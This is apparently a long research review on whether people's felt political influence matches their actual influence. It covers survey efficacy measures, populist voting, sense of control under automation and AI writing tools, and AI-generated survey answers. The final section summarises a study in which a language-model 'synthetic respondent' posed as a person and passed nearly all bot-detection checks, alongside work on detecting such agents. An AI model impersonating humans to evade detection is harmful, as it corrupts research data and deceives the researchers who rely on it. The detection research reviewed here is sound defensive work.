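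Other American studies mostly found smaller gaps. Among those that Enns cites, Bartels found unequal responsiveness in the Senate but couldn't rule out equal responsiveness in the House. Bhatti and Erikson repeated the Senate analysis with much larger samples and found no evidence of a gap. Brunner, Ross and Washington compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how rich and poor neighborhoods had voted on the same proposals. They concluded that less income didn't mean less representation. Their comparison has the advantage of using real votes instead of poll answers.

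A systematic review by Elkjær and Klitgaard, *Economic inequality and political responsiveness*, reports that published research finds smaller gaps between income groups in the United States than in other developed democracies, contrary to theoretical expectations. Some of the European gaps may come from the same method. Enns lists Schakel, who studied the Netherlands, and Mathisen, who studied Norway, among the researchers who followed Gilens and found stark differences. But Enns reanalyzed only American data, so the European gaps could still be real.

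Gilens and Page haven't shown that average Americans lack influence, and Enns hasn't shown that they have it, so it is harder to judge whether people who say they have no influence are right.

### Differences between people

In 2000, near the end of the period that Gilens and Page studied, Americans' external efficacy averaged 46.8 out of 100. If only the richest fifth of the public had any influence, and all of them gave the most confident answers possible, the other four fifths would still have averaged 33.5, which means many people without influence would have felt they had some. If policy instead follows what the general public wants, the same average may well understate people's influence.

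Researchers have also wondered why a majority without influence wouldn't vote its politicians out. Bhatti and Erikson reason that politicians could ignore most voters only if those voters failed to realize it or didn't care enough to act. Enns argued in 2015 that there is no backlash because policy usually matches what middle-income Americans want. Gilens took this to mean that middle-income Americans don't notice or don't mind their lack of influence because they are fairly satisfied with the results.

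The efficacy surveys fit poorly with that account. If people judged their influence by results, and the results mostly suited them, they should feel heard. But in 2024, most of their answers were that officials don't care or that people like them have no say. Americans may misjudge their influence, but they aren't complacent about it. They may keep voting for the same parties because they expect the alternatives to ignore them too.

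Comparisons between social groups offer some support for the idea that felt influence reflects actual influence. American graduates, who tend to earn more, have felt more heard than other people, as one would expect if money brings influence. But graduates may also feel heard because officials are polite to them or because they are used to speaking up at work, neither of which affects policy.

Felt influence may not follow actual influence when men and women are compared. Using Gilens's data and approach, Kopkin and Roberts found essentially no relationship between women's preferences and which policies passed, and Mathisen found a negative one. Yet American men and women report nearly the same external efficacy. Enns attributes the results for women to Simpson's paradox, in which case the efficacy scores may be about right. Another possibility is that the results are correct and women haven't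 noticed how little influence they have. It would be circular to reject the policy results because they conflict with how women feel, and then cite the agreement between felt and actual influence as evidence that feelings are accurate.

Comparing countries that hold binding referendums with those that don't is a promising test. These referendums give voters actual influence almost by definition, because the majority decides the result. Switzerland holds national referendums several times a year, and the share of people there who feel they have a say is well above the OECD average. This suggests that felt influence may follow actual influence, but Switzerland is unusual in other ways, and people's standards differ between countries, as they did between China and Mexico.

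### A good result or a real say?

Even within one country, people may answer a question about influence according to whether they like what the government has done. In the OECD survey, people who had backed a governing party were more likely than others to feel they had a say. They may have more actual influence between elections, because a government has reason to look after its supporters, or they may simply be pleased with the result.

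American institutions could also lead people to underestimate their influence. Changes that 80 percent of the public wanted failed more often than they passed, in part because a bill has to get through two chambers and past the president. A woman who always sides with a large majority would still see most of the changes she wants fail. She could reasonably feel ignored even if politicians gave her views as much weight as anyone's. An affluent voter could likewise have substantial influence without feeling it, since support from four out of five affluent people raises a change's chance of passing to only 45 percent.

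An experiment could separate influence from satisfaction. A city could offer each neighborhood either a playground or a bus shelter. Residents would decide by binding vote in a randomly chosen half of the neighborhoods, and the city would toss a coin in the rest. Researchers would then ask residents how much say they had, and compare answers after a vote and after a coin toss, separately for people who got their choice and people who didn't. If people who got their choice report just as much say after a coin toss as after a vote, the question measures satisfaction. If people who didn't get their choice report more say after a vote than after a coin toss, it measures something closer to influence.

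The British experiment on AI in government gives some reason for optimism. Participants who read about better services reported more trust but felt less in control, so they evidently didn't take good results as proof that they had a say, at least when the government was hypothetical.

### Changes over time

The evidence is weakest on whether surveys can detect a loss of influence over time, which they must do to serve as a warning. External efficacy fell by about 46 points between 1952 and 2024. Gilens and Page combined all their questions from 1981 to 2002 into one estimate for each group, so their results can't show whether responsiveness also fell.

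Dividing the data by period would reveal a change in responsiveness only if the change were very large. The estimate for average citizens on their own was 0.64, with a standard error of 0.08. With half the questions in each period, each estimate would have a standard error of about 0.11, and the difference between them one of about 0.16. Responsiveness would have to change by roughly 0.31, about half of its original level, before researchers could be reasonably sure that the change wasn't due to chance.

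A longer version of Gilens's data covers 2,334 questions from 1964 to 2006, a period that includes the sharp fall in efficacy that began in the late 1960s. But it includes only subjects that pollsters thought worth asking about. Gilens and Page note that narrow matters, such as a tax break for one or two firms, are underrepresented. If people were losing influence mainly on such matters, measured responsiveness could stay level while they correctly felt less influential.

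Enns suggests that reports of powerlessness, with headlines such as "Politicians listen to rich people, not you", may have left voters with a lower sense of political efficacy than the facts warrant. Enns doesn't test this, and it can't be the main explanation for the decline. External efficacy had already fallen by 21 points by 2000, and Gilens didn't publish the first of these findings until 2005.

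Still, feeling powerless could cause people to lose influence, as well as result from losing it. If people don't vote because they believe nobody listens, politicians have less reason to listen to them. Felt and actual influence would then fall together, even if the original belief was wrong.

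## Does felt powerlessness drive populist voting?

Some people who feel that politicians ignore them stay home on election day, but others vote for populist parties, which promise to return power to ordinary people. Most researchers follow the political scientist Cas Mudde in defining populism as a set of ideas that divides society into a virtuous people and a corrupt elite, and holds that politics should carry out the people's will. Parties on both the right and the left can hold these ideas. The radical right usually combines them with hostility to immigrants, and the radical left with opposition to capitalism.

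A common explanation of populist success is that people who feel powerless vote for parties that promise to restore control. On this account, they come to feel powerless after losses they can't stop, such as a factory closing or their way of life no longer being respected. *Lacking control* (Heinisch and Jansesberger, 2022) adds that populists present radical change as a return to something familiar, which makes it less frightening to people who already feel overwhelmed. But parties may also produce the feeling of powerlessness by repeatedly telling voters that nobody listens to them.

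### Measuring the same opinion twice

Questionnaires on populist attitudes include questions about whether the elite is corrupt and self-serving, which closely resemble the external-efficacy statement that officials don't care. Someone who thinks politicians care only about themselves will agree with both, so a correlation between populist attitudes and low external efficacy is partly circular. If two four-question scales shared one question and the other six were completely unrelated, the scales would still correlate at 0.25.

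Geurkink, Zaslove and colleagues (2019), in *Is populism about more than discontent?*, argue that low trust, low external efficacy and populist attitudes are all negative views of the establishment, but that only populist attitudes include an alternative to it. They tested this on 1,351 Dutch respondents in spring 2018. People with stronger populist attitudes were more likely to vote for a populist party, and no more or less likely to abstain. Low trust, by contrast, was mainly linked to not voting. *Who supports populism and what attracts them to it* (2016), based on 1,577 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, also found that support for populism is distinct from low external efficacy. Support was strongest in stigmatized groups whose members struggle to find a positive social identity.

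The scales aren't interchangeable, but separating them statistically can be misleading. Feeling ignored may lead people to adopt populist ideas, which then lead them to vote for a populist party. If so, an analysis that holds populist ideas constant will hide the effect of feeling ignored.

### Robots and the radical right

The most careful evidence on economic loss concerns industrial robots. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*, studied voting in 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. They used age, gender, education and region to estimate which jobs each person would probably have held before the robots came. Current jobs could mislead, because a man who would once have worked in a car plant may now drive a taxi and look unaffected. They then combined the automation risk of the estimated jobs with the pace at which the country was installing robots.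 Because a country's own economy could affect both robot adoption and voting, they used robot adoption in other countries to isolate the effect of robots on voting.

Anelli and colleagues found that people one standard deviation more exposed to robots were 2.8 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party, a large difference for parties that averaged 5.7 percent of the vote across districts. With a different rating of which jobs are at risk, the estimate was 1.3 points. More exposed people also reported less political efficacy. The researchers call it self-efficacy, which suggests confidence in one's own political abilities more than a belief that government listens.

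Both results fit the explanation, but they don't show that lower efficacy caused the votes. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract, more anxious, and less satisfied with their lives and with democracy, and any of these could have mattered more. The part of the effect that works through efficacy is

a × b,

where a is how far exposure lowers efficacy, and b is how much a given loss of efficacy raises the radical-right vote among equally exposed people. The study estimates a but not b. If exposure lowered efficacy by 0.1 standard deviations and each standard deviation of lost efficacy added 3 points to the radical-right vote (both invented figures), efficacy would account for only 0.3 of the 2.8 points.

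It also isn't obvious why people who lose out to robots turn right, when left-wing parties offer them redistribution. Anelli and colleagues found no gain for the left. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig suspects that the decline of labor unions is part of the reason. Workers may also blame immigrants for the effects of automation. In an experiment by Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, participants proposed laying off more immigrant workers when automation caused the layoffs than when a company restructuring did.

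### Control over one's own life

Heinisch and Jansesberger avoided the circularity by using the World Values Survey's question on control over one's life, which doesn't mention politics. The question was also in the 2017 European Values Study. They compared people who found a radical populist party most appealing with people who preferred a mainstream party. The table gives odds ratios calculated from their published coefficients, where 1 means no difference.

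| Comparison | Radical right | Radical left |
|---|---|---|
| Three points less control on the ten-point scale | 1.40 | 1.17 |
| Most negative view of immigration, compared with most positive | 3.81 | 0.97 |
| Left-wing economic views, compared with centrist | 1.07 | 1.80 |
| Right-wing economic views, compared with centrist | 1.41 | 0.93 |
| Completed secondary education, compared with not | 0.54 | 0.76 |

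People who feel less control over their lives are somewhat more drawn to radical parties on both the left and the right. If 15 percent of people who feel fairly in control prefer a radical-right party, about 20 percent of otherwise similar people who score three points lower on the sense-of-control scale would.

Other studies find that personal troubles matter little. In *Populism, Persistent Republicanism and Declinism*, Elchardus and Spruyt surveyed 2,330 Dutch-speaking Belgians and found that support for populism depended mostly on the belief that society is in decline. Neither a weak economic position nor dissatisfaction with one's own life directly affected support. *Discontent With What?*, a study of support for the Alternative for Germany, concludes that populism benefits from collective but not individual discontent. *Economic correlates of populist attitudes* (2017) found that people's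 view of the national economy explained populist attitudes better than their own hardship did.

These results can be reconciled. A small effect can show up among the nearly 12,000 people in the radical-right comparison and be missed in a smaller survey. Personal insecurity may also affect voting indirectly, by making people gloomier about society. Still, feeling that the country is out of control probably matters most, and people who are financially secure can feel that too.

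### Immigration, status and ideology

Views on immigration predict radical-right support much better than felt control does. Going from the top of the control scale to the bottom multiplies the odds of preferring a radical-right party by about 2.7, and few people are at the bottom. Going across the full range of views on immigration multiplies the odds by about 3.8. Many radical-right voters may simply agree with their party's policies, as other parties' voters do.

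Loss of status is another explanation. Buchmayr (2025), in *The Electoral Coalition of the Radical Right in Western Europe*, describes how male industrial workers, once a social ideal, have lost standing in economies that reward education. Losing status differs from feeling powerless, since a retired foreman may control his life as much as ever and still resent that people no longer look up to him. Buchmayr sorts the voters of 15 radical-right parties into four types with different likely motives, including economic insecurity, defense of economic status and protest against lost cultural dominance. He also cites a finding that at least a third of radical-right voters have moderate or progressive views on migration. Feeling powerless could therefore matter for some of these voters and not for others.

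Researchers can't fully separate the explanations by holding immigration attitudes constant, because feeling powerless may help cause those attitudes. Heinisch and Jansesberger cite research in which people with low perceived control were more prejudiced against immigrants, and a British study in which hostility to immigrants declined after Brexit seemed to restore control. When Anelli and colleagues added occupation and basic values to their analysis, the estimated effect of robots on radical-right voting fell by about a quarter, though they warn that automation may have changed people's values. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), a later version of the study, reports that the effect remained after controlling for nativism and status threat.

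### Why some people abstain instead

Someone who is sure that no party could change anything has as little reason to vote for a populist as for anyone else. A summary of research by IFOW, a British institute that studies the future of work, reports that the radical right mainly attracts people who fear moving down in the world, while those already in hardship become more apathetic. It adds that people's perception of the risk from automation is hard to measure.

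But people who abstain don't always feel powerless. For *Channelling discontent?*, Kemmers interviewed Dutch people who had deliberately not voted and others who supported the Party for Freedom (PVV), a radical-right party. On two of the three dimensions of efficacy that Kemmers distinguishes, the non-voters did not lack political fulfillment.

Studies that include only voters can exaggerate how often powerlessness leads to populist voting. If 40 of 100 people who feel powerless stay home and 15 vote for a populist party, the party gets 25 percent of those who vote but only 15 percent of the whole group.

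### Which comes first?

The Dutch election of 2002 is an unusually good test of whether discontent comes before populist support. The List Pim Fortuyn (LPF) won 17 percent of the vote but hadn't existed at the previous election in 1998, so its campaign can't have caused the discontent voters felt then. *Explaining the rise of the LPF* uses interviews with the same people in both years. Their discontent with politics in 1998 helped explain who voted for the LPF in 2002, though their policy preferences mattered more.

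But discontent also grows after people start supporting a populist party. *Expressing or fuelling discontent?* (2016) followed Dutch respondents through six waves of interviews between 2008 and 2013 and concluded that discontent was both a cause and a consequence of populist support. In *It's not just Trump*, a plain-language account of the research, van der Brug, de Lange and Rooduijn (2016) report that supporters of the PVV and the left-wing Socialist Party later became more discontented, whatever their original reasons for supporting the party. They think this is probably because supporters hear more of the party's attacks on the elite. Studies that measure discontent and party support only once therefore overestimate how much discontent drives the vote, because some of the discontent they measure is a result of supporting the party.

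A Belgian panel study found a similar pattern for political trust. *A Spiral of Distrust* (2016) compares interviews from 2009 with questionnaires that 792 of the same people returned in 2014. In Flanders, people who had voted for the nationalist N-VA or the radical-right Vlaams Belang lost more trust than those who had voted for the Christian Democrats, even after adjusting for their initial trust.

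Populist voters might go on losing trust in politics for the same reasons as before they chose a populist party, rather than because of that choice. The Belgian study offers some evidence against this. People who cast blank or invalid ballots in 2009 showed no comparable further loss of trust, although such ballots are also associated with distrust. But the study had only 500 Flemish respondents, so few of them can have cast such ballots. Trust can also fall without a populist party. During Belgium's long political crisis, it fell by about half a point on a ten-point scale in Flanders and by a full point in French-speaking Wallonia, which had no major protest party.

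### When the outsiders govern

If populist supporters feel unheard because they think the wrong people are in power, they should feel more heard once their own party governs, as election winners generally do. *Becoming part of the gang?* (Krause and Wagner, 2019) examined 36 populist parties in 23 EU countries, using a 2014 survey that asked whether parliament takes citizens' concerns seriously. People who felt unheard were more inclined to vote for eight of the parties and less inclined to vote for nine. The negative relationship was strongest for Fidesz in Hungary and Smer in Slovakia, which both governed alone. Older and larger parties, and those with more experience in government, generally benefited less from voters who felt unheard.

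A governing party may also attract new voters who were already content, so this comparison can't show that the same supporters changed their minds. Buchmayr cites more direct evidence from Haugsgjerd that radical-right supporters become less mistrustful of political elites when their party is in government. Sharing power doesn't always have this effect, though. The N-VA joined the Flemish regional government in 2009, yet by 2014 its voters' trust in regional institutions had fallen by 1.1 points, not much less than the 1.4-point fall for federal institutions. The party was still in opposition at the federal level and may have kept campaigning as an outsider.

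Questions about populist attitudes have the same weakness. *Populists Vote for Populists, Right?*, which covers 23 countries, found that answers to these questions explain support for populists in opposition but not for populists in power. The published version, *How populist attitudes scales fail to capture support for populists in power*, argues that the questions equate "the elite" with politicians, while populists in office often attack journalists, academics, civil servants and business leaders instead. A Fidesz voter can therefore believe in a corrupt elite and still feel that parliament listens.

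### What campaigns do to the indicator

Felt powerlessness probably leads some people to vote for populists, but the parties then add to the feeling, which makes external efficacy harder to use as a warning sign. Suppose a quarter of adults support a populist party and its message lowers their external efficacy scores by 12 points. The national average falls by 3 points, although nobody has lost any influence. If the party then wins and its supporters' scores rise by 20 points, the average rises by 5 as long as other people's scores don't change, even if the new government has made it harder for its opponents to be heard.

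A party's campaign can lower voters' sense of efficacy by misleading them or by pointing out a real loss they had overlooked, and researchers can't tell which happened from efficacy scores alone.

Researchers can check whether efficacy fell only among one party's supporters. A decline among supporters of every party and among people who don't vote is harder to attribute to a single campaign. The American decline was not confined to one party, but campaigns could still have contributed to it, since candidates of both parties can campaign against the federal government.

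## Can people tell how much control they have when a machine does the work?

Survey researchers can't rerun an election to find out whether a voter who feels powerless is right. In a laboratory, researchers can decide how much control a person has, and then ask how much the person feels. For a simple task, they usually define control as

control = P(outcome if the person acts) − P(outcome if the person does not act).

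Suppose a green light comes on 75 percent of the time when someone presses a button and 50 percent of the time when they don't. Their control is the difference, 25 percentage points. If the light comes on 75 percent of the time either way, they have no control, although most of their presses will still seem to work. The middle class in the imaginary country ruled by the rich was in the same position, because it usually got what it wanted from a government that ignored it.

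### Buttons and lottery tickets

In 1979 the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson had students try the button task and estimate their control. Depressed students were better at recognizing when they had none, while other students tended to think they had some. This finding became known as depressive realism. If it were true, survey researchers would have a reason to trust gloomy respondents more than cheerful ones.

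Later studies haven't supported depressive realism. *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* found that depressed and non-depressed people judged their control similarly, and that both groups overestimated it. Disabled World's *Depressive Realism* describes a more recent replication, whose co-author Don Moore says the evidence doesn't support the idea.

The overestimates are easier to understand if people press the button often. Suppose someone presses on 32 of 40 trials, and the light comes on three quarters of the time whether they press or not. They see it come on 24 times after a press and 6 times without one. To discover that they have no control, they need to compare 24 out of 32 with 6 out of 8, but the 24 successes are much easier to remember. Someone who presses on every trial can't make this comparison because they never see how often the light comes on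 without a press.

In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) defined the illusion as expecting to succeed more often than the objective odds justify. Langer predicted that people would experience it when a game of chance has features of a game of skill, such as choice or competition. In the best-known experiment, people who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it, while people who had been given one wanted $1.96. Clark and Wohl (2021) describe another of Langer's experiments, in which some participants were involved with their ticket over several days and others only on the day of purchase. When offered a ticket with obviously better odds, 64 percent of the first group kept their original ticket, compared with 32 percent of the second.

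The result for choice has held up poorly. The blog post *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) quotes psychologists who made four failed attempts in the 1990s to replicate Langer's result and a related one. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, people received 50 cents and could bet any amount of it on a number from 1 to 6. They bet 21 cents on average whether or not they had chosen the number.

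Klusowski and colleagues suggest that Langer's participants may have liked the ticket they picked, or expected to regret selling it if it won. Prior beliefs can also be mistaken for an effect of choice. Suppose 30 of 100 people think the middle one of three tickets is lucky. If everyone chooses, all 30 get the ticket they think is lucky. If the researcher hands out tickets at random, only about 10 of the 30 do. The choosers will be more optimistic on average, even though choosing didn't change anyone's beliefs.

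In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (2024), Monson, James and colleagues repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people, who guessed which of three boxes held a dollar. About 22 percent of people who had chosen a box wrongly gave the boxes unequal chances, and so did about the same share of people who hadn't. Superstitious people were more likely to make this mistake. So a meaningless choice probably doesn't make people think they can affect the result, though these experiments give little evidence about Langer's other conditions, such as long involvement.

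### Taking credit for someone else's action

People can also be wrong about whether they acted at all. Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley showed this in 1999 by having two people move one computer mouse together, guiding a cursor over a screen of small pictures. Every so often they stopped and rated how much they had intended the stop. One of the two was secretly working for the researchers and sometimes forced the cursor to stop on a chosen picture, such as a swan. The real participant heard words through headphones. Participants were more likely to feel they had intended a forced stop on the swan if they heard "swan" a few seconds before it than if they heard the word half a minute before or just after.

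Wegner and Wheatley concluded that people infer that they caused an action, rather than perceiving it directly. They make this inference when a matching thought comes shortly before the action and no other cause is obvious. A writing assistant that finishes a sentence just as the writer thinks of the ending meets the first condition. It doesn't fully meet the second, because the writer can see the suggestion appear. A week later, though, the writer may not remember whether the phrase was theirs.

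### An autopilot with four settings

Since people can misjudge what they caused, researchers have looked for a measure that doesn't rely on asking them about it. One candidate is intentional binding, in which a voluntary action and its effect seem closer together in time than a similar involuntary movement and its effect. A shorter estimate of the gap might therefore indicate a stronger sense of agency.

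Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both this measure and ordinary ratings in a flight simulator. Thirteen people from the French aerospace lab watched an aircraft follow its route and changed its heading when another aircraft got in the way. The computer always detected the conflict, but took over more of the remaining work at each level of automation:

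| Level | Chooses the new heading | Enters it | Presses the button to engage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Computer | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and entry | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

After a delay of 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, participants saw a message showing whether the conflict was resolved, and they estimated how long the delay had been. After nine trials at each level, they also rated how strongly they had caused the maneuver, from 0 to 3. With each step toward full automation, the estimated delays got longer and the ratings fell. The average within-person correlation between the two measures was −0.84. But each correlation rests on only four points, and any two measures that change steadily across four levels will be strongly correlated.

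At the first three levels, the aircraft didn't turn until the participant pressed the button. By the formula above, pressing it made about the same difference to whether the conflict was resolved at each of these levels. But participants lost influence over which way the aircraft turned, and they noticed. Pressing the button evidently didn't feel like full control when the computer had made the decision.

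It is less certain that the time estimates measured agency. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, a review, interprets the flight results as showing that automation also weakens people's perception that an action causes its effect. In 2012 the psychologist Marc Buehner reported that people perceive a shortened interval even when a machine presses the button, which suggests that binding comes largely from believing that one event causes another. Workload could also matter, because participants who have just worked out a heading are busier than those who have only watched, and time may seem to pass faster when people are busy. Berberian and colleagues also found no clear effect of automation at the shortest delay. They think binding occurs only within a range of delays that depends on the task.

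The ratings are easier to interpret, but the test was easy because participants saw exactly which steps the computer had taken over and tried all four levels in one session. An office worker whose software gradually takes over more decisions may have neither advantage.

### Whose instructions does the machine follow?

Owners can still feel some control over a machine that works by itself. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots and rate their feelings of control, responsibility and the like on a five-point scale. The table, calculated from the published estimates, shows how much lower the average rating would be than for a robot the user steers directly.

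| Robot | Acts by itself? | Who determines what it does | Difference in felt agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered by the user | No | User | 0 |
| Taught by the user | Yes | User | −0.9 |
| Steered remotely by a professional | No | Outsider | −2.0 |
| Fully autonomous | Yes | Manufacturer | −1.9 |

Participants expected to feel much less agency when an outsider controlled the robot, and it hardly mattered whether the outsider steered it live or programmed it in advance. They were all under 35 and mostly women, and none of them used the robots. But the result makes sense, since a robot that waters the plants the way its owner taught it still does what the owner wants. Most people use AI systems that a company has trained, although they can give the systems instructions.

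### Writing with an AI

In experiments on writing tools, people use the machine before they rate it. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a short story alone one day and another with ChatGPT the next. For the second story, students were randomly assigned to one of three ways of working with the AI. Some worked with it throughout, some came up with the idea and outline before the AI wrote the text, and the rest let the AI do everything and could only accept or reject the results.

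Among students who could only approve the AI's work, average agreement that the process was flexible enough to achieve what they wanted fell from 5.10 to 4.31 on a seven-point scale. It didn't fall as much in the other groups, though the difference between the groups' changes could be due to chance. One student felt "super removed from the content of the story." Raters also found the approve-only students' stories slightly less interesting than the ones they had written alone. The AI was an old model, ChatGPT 3.5, and a newer one might write better stories without making students feel any more involved.

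The students had good reason to notice how little control they had, because they had written a story themselves the day before and the researchers had now forbidden them to contribute ideas. But the hypothetical recruiter who approves an AI shortlist every morning may never have made one by hand, and nobody has told her that her judgment isn't wanted.

When people can choose how much to delegate, the results are less clear. In *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), 398 people wrote an essay about the four-day workweek, some of them without AI. One group had an ordinary chatbot. Another had a chatbot that would discuss the essay but wouldn't write any of it until the participant had stated a position and a supporting argument. Text copied from the AI made up 47 percent of the average essay in the first group and 27 percent in the second, but these two groups did not differ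 significantly in how in control they felt while writing. The estimated sense of control was higher in the second group, so a real but modest difference is possible.

The people who copied more weren't necessarily wrong about how much control they had. They could have written every word themselves, and they chose to paste a paragraph instead. The question was about control "during the writing process," and someone can control that process while having little influence on what the essay argues.

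Giving an AI more personal information doesn't necessarily make people feel more in control. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 46 people read two opposing articles and then wrote an essay with AI suggestions. For half of them, the AI used only the passages they had highlighted, which gave them more influence over its suggestions. This half still reported less autonomy and ownership than the others, took less credit for the essay and edited it less. Qin and colleagues think these participants had started highlighting to give the AI material rather than to understand the articles.

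Choosing among a machine's options can have a similar effect. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) tested a tool for making images, stories and videos that has users first settle details it would otherwise fill in itself. Eight colleagues at their institution rated it on a five-point scale where 3 meant no change. Their ratings averaged 4.1 for agency and 3.9 for control, but only 3.2 for ownership and 2.8 for authorship. One participant had chosen from the tool's suggestions at every step and by the end didn't know "if this was what I wanted in the first place." Eight people can't establish much, but a survey that asked this participant only about the number of choices would have missed that doubt.

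In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), another study of writing assistants, participants linked their sense of control to having to do more of the writing themselves. This suggests that feeling in control conflicts with the usual reason for using AI, which is to do less work.

### More capable, with less influence

An AI can make people better at a task while reducing their influence over how it is done. If a job applicant gets interviews from 20 of every 100 letters she writes alone and from 30 of every 100 she writes with a chatbot, the chatbot has made her better at getting interviews.

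Her influence over the letters is how much their content depends on what she wants to say. When she writes alone, the chance that a letter opens with her volunteer work is 90 percent if she wants it to and 10 percent if she doesn't, a difference of 80 points. If she mostly accepts the chatbot's drafts, the chances might be 60 and 40 percent, a difference of 20 points. She could truthfully report that AI gives her more control over her career and less over her letters. Job-control surveys measure influence over work methods, so they would detect the loss, while a general question about control over life might detect only the gain.

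The daily chatbot users whom Beacock and colleagues interviewed felt better able to get tasks done, think clearly, manage their emotions and deal with other people. Fewer described gains in dealing with institutions. One who did, a parent in Singapore, had used AI to learn about autism services for a son and felt better able to judge clinicians' expertise.

Participants who felt more capable kept using AI even after serious errors. Ten hours before a meeting, one business owner's chatbot failed to deliver an investor presentation it had repeatedly promised, but she didn't consider giving up the chatbot. People with unstable lives and little support gained the most, but they may also have had the fewest people to tell them when the AI was wrong. Some users worried about losing skills, including one who caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum.

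Such a loss could make AI feel more empowering. Suppose someone can handle 50 percent of their work problems alone and 80 percent with AI, so the AI adds 30 points. After two years without practice, they can handle only 30 percent alone. The AI now adds 50 points, although they still handle only 80 percent with it. In aviation and industry, losing skills becomes dangerous when the automation fails. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 among accidents that suggest operators may be unable to understand the situation and take back control.

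It is also hard for daily users to judge what AI has done for them. One woman in Singapore credited it with her faster career growth and higher pay, and she may be right. But she has no recent experience of working without it, just as a person who presses the button on every trial doesn't see what happens when it isn't pressed.

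## How far do AI-generated answers distort online surveys?

In the writing experiments, the researchers knew who was using AI. A researcher who receives a completed questionnaire over the internet usually can't be sure that a person filled it in. Several kinds of bad answers are easy to confuse:

- **Older fraud:** People rush through surveys for the money, take the same one many times, or run simple programs that click more or less at random.
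- **Chatbot-assisted answers:** A real person takes the survey but lets a chatbot write or choose some of the answers.
- **Synthetic respondents:** An AI program completes the whole survey as if it were a person.

Honest answers from people whose opinions AI has influenced are a separate matter, because those people still mean what they say.

Older kinds of fraud are probably still a bigger problem than AI-generated answers. NORC's *Fraud problem reshaping survey research* cites a January 2026 industry webinar that attributed most survey fraud to click farms, where low-paid workers operate rows of devices. Researchers have also blamed bots too readily in the past. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a 2022 paper that judged that humans had completed less than 3 percent of its questionnaires, but later papers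 attributed most of the bad answers to people.

### How few false answers it takes

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a synthetic respondent from a commercial language model. For each survey, it took on an invented age, education, income and other traits, and kept its answers consistent with its earlier ones. Westwood gave it 20 standard questions for catching bots and inattentive people, 300 times each. It passed all but 10 of the 6,000 trials (99.8 percent).

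Westwood then looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 false answers would have changed which candidate was ahead, and between 55 and 97 would have put the wrong candidate ahead by more than the margin of error.

These numbers are small mainly because the race was close. In a poll of 1,599 people, a one-point lead is 16 people, so 17 extra answers for the other candidate would reverse it, whether they came from an AI or from careless human respondents. Surveys of felt influence have no winner to change, and shifting their percentages takes more false answers. In a poll of the same size, lowering the share who feel powerless from 57 to 54 percent would require adding about 89 false answers, all reporting a feeling of control.

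### Possible or common?

The paper won a prize from *PNAS*, the journal that published it, as Dartmouth announced in *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) sharply criticized the paper in *Reply to Westwood*, which the journal rejected in May 2026. The five critics work at Microsoft Research, NORC, Old Dominion University, Duke University and the opt-in panel Prolific. Andrew Gordon works for Prolific, and David Rothschild used to advise the company. They therefore have some interest in the answer, though this doesn't make their argument wrong.

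Critics argue that Westwood showed only that a program can complete a survey once a person gives it the link. To contaminate a panel, the program would also have to get an account, build a believable history, receive invitations and go unnoticed across many surveys. Westwood doesn't test any of this, but acknowledges that an attacker would need accounts and would have to be selected. The critics also complain that Westwood withheld the program's code, so nobody else can check the results. This complaint is fair, even though there is an obvious reason to withhold the code.

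Westwood and Samuel Frederick later offered evidence from real respondents, using typing speed and pasting to look for AI on one platform. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports Westwood and Frederick's estimate as 4.4 percent. Rothschild and colleagues object that Westwood and Frederick didn't publish their questionnaire, sampling procedure or analysis, and think ordinary precautions would have lowered the figure.

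### Counting synthetic respondents

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They flagged 11 to 16 percent of respondents as automated on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, and 1 percent or less on every other platform. Most of the flagged answers on MTurk were too poor to have come from a modern chatbot, so they probably came from older kinds of bots.

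Prolific paid for the study and built the detector used in it. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector recognized all 125 surveys that AI systems completed in a test and flagged none of the 124 that humans completed. Westwood, who had declined to join the project, objects that outsiders can't test the detector. The objection has some merit, because the 125 surveys came from only five AI systems, and someone trying to cheat might use a different one.

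In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tests for detecting AI to 211 people in person to measure how often real humans fail them, a comparison that most earlier work lacked. People failed some of the tests so often that those tests were useless. Of the people tested in person, 2.4 percent failed at least one of the five best tests, compared with 6 percent of respondents on Prolific, about 20 percent on a Qualtrics panel and 41 percent on MTurk. The researchers published their materials.

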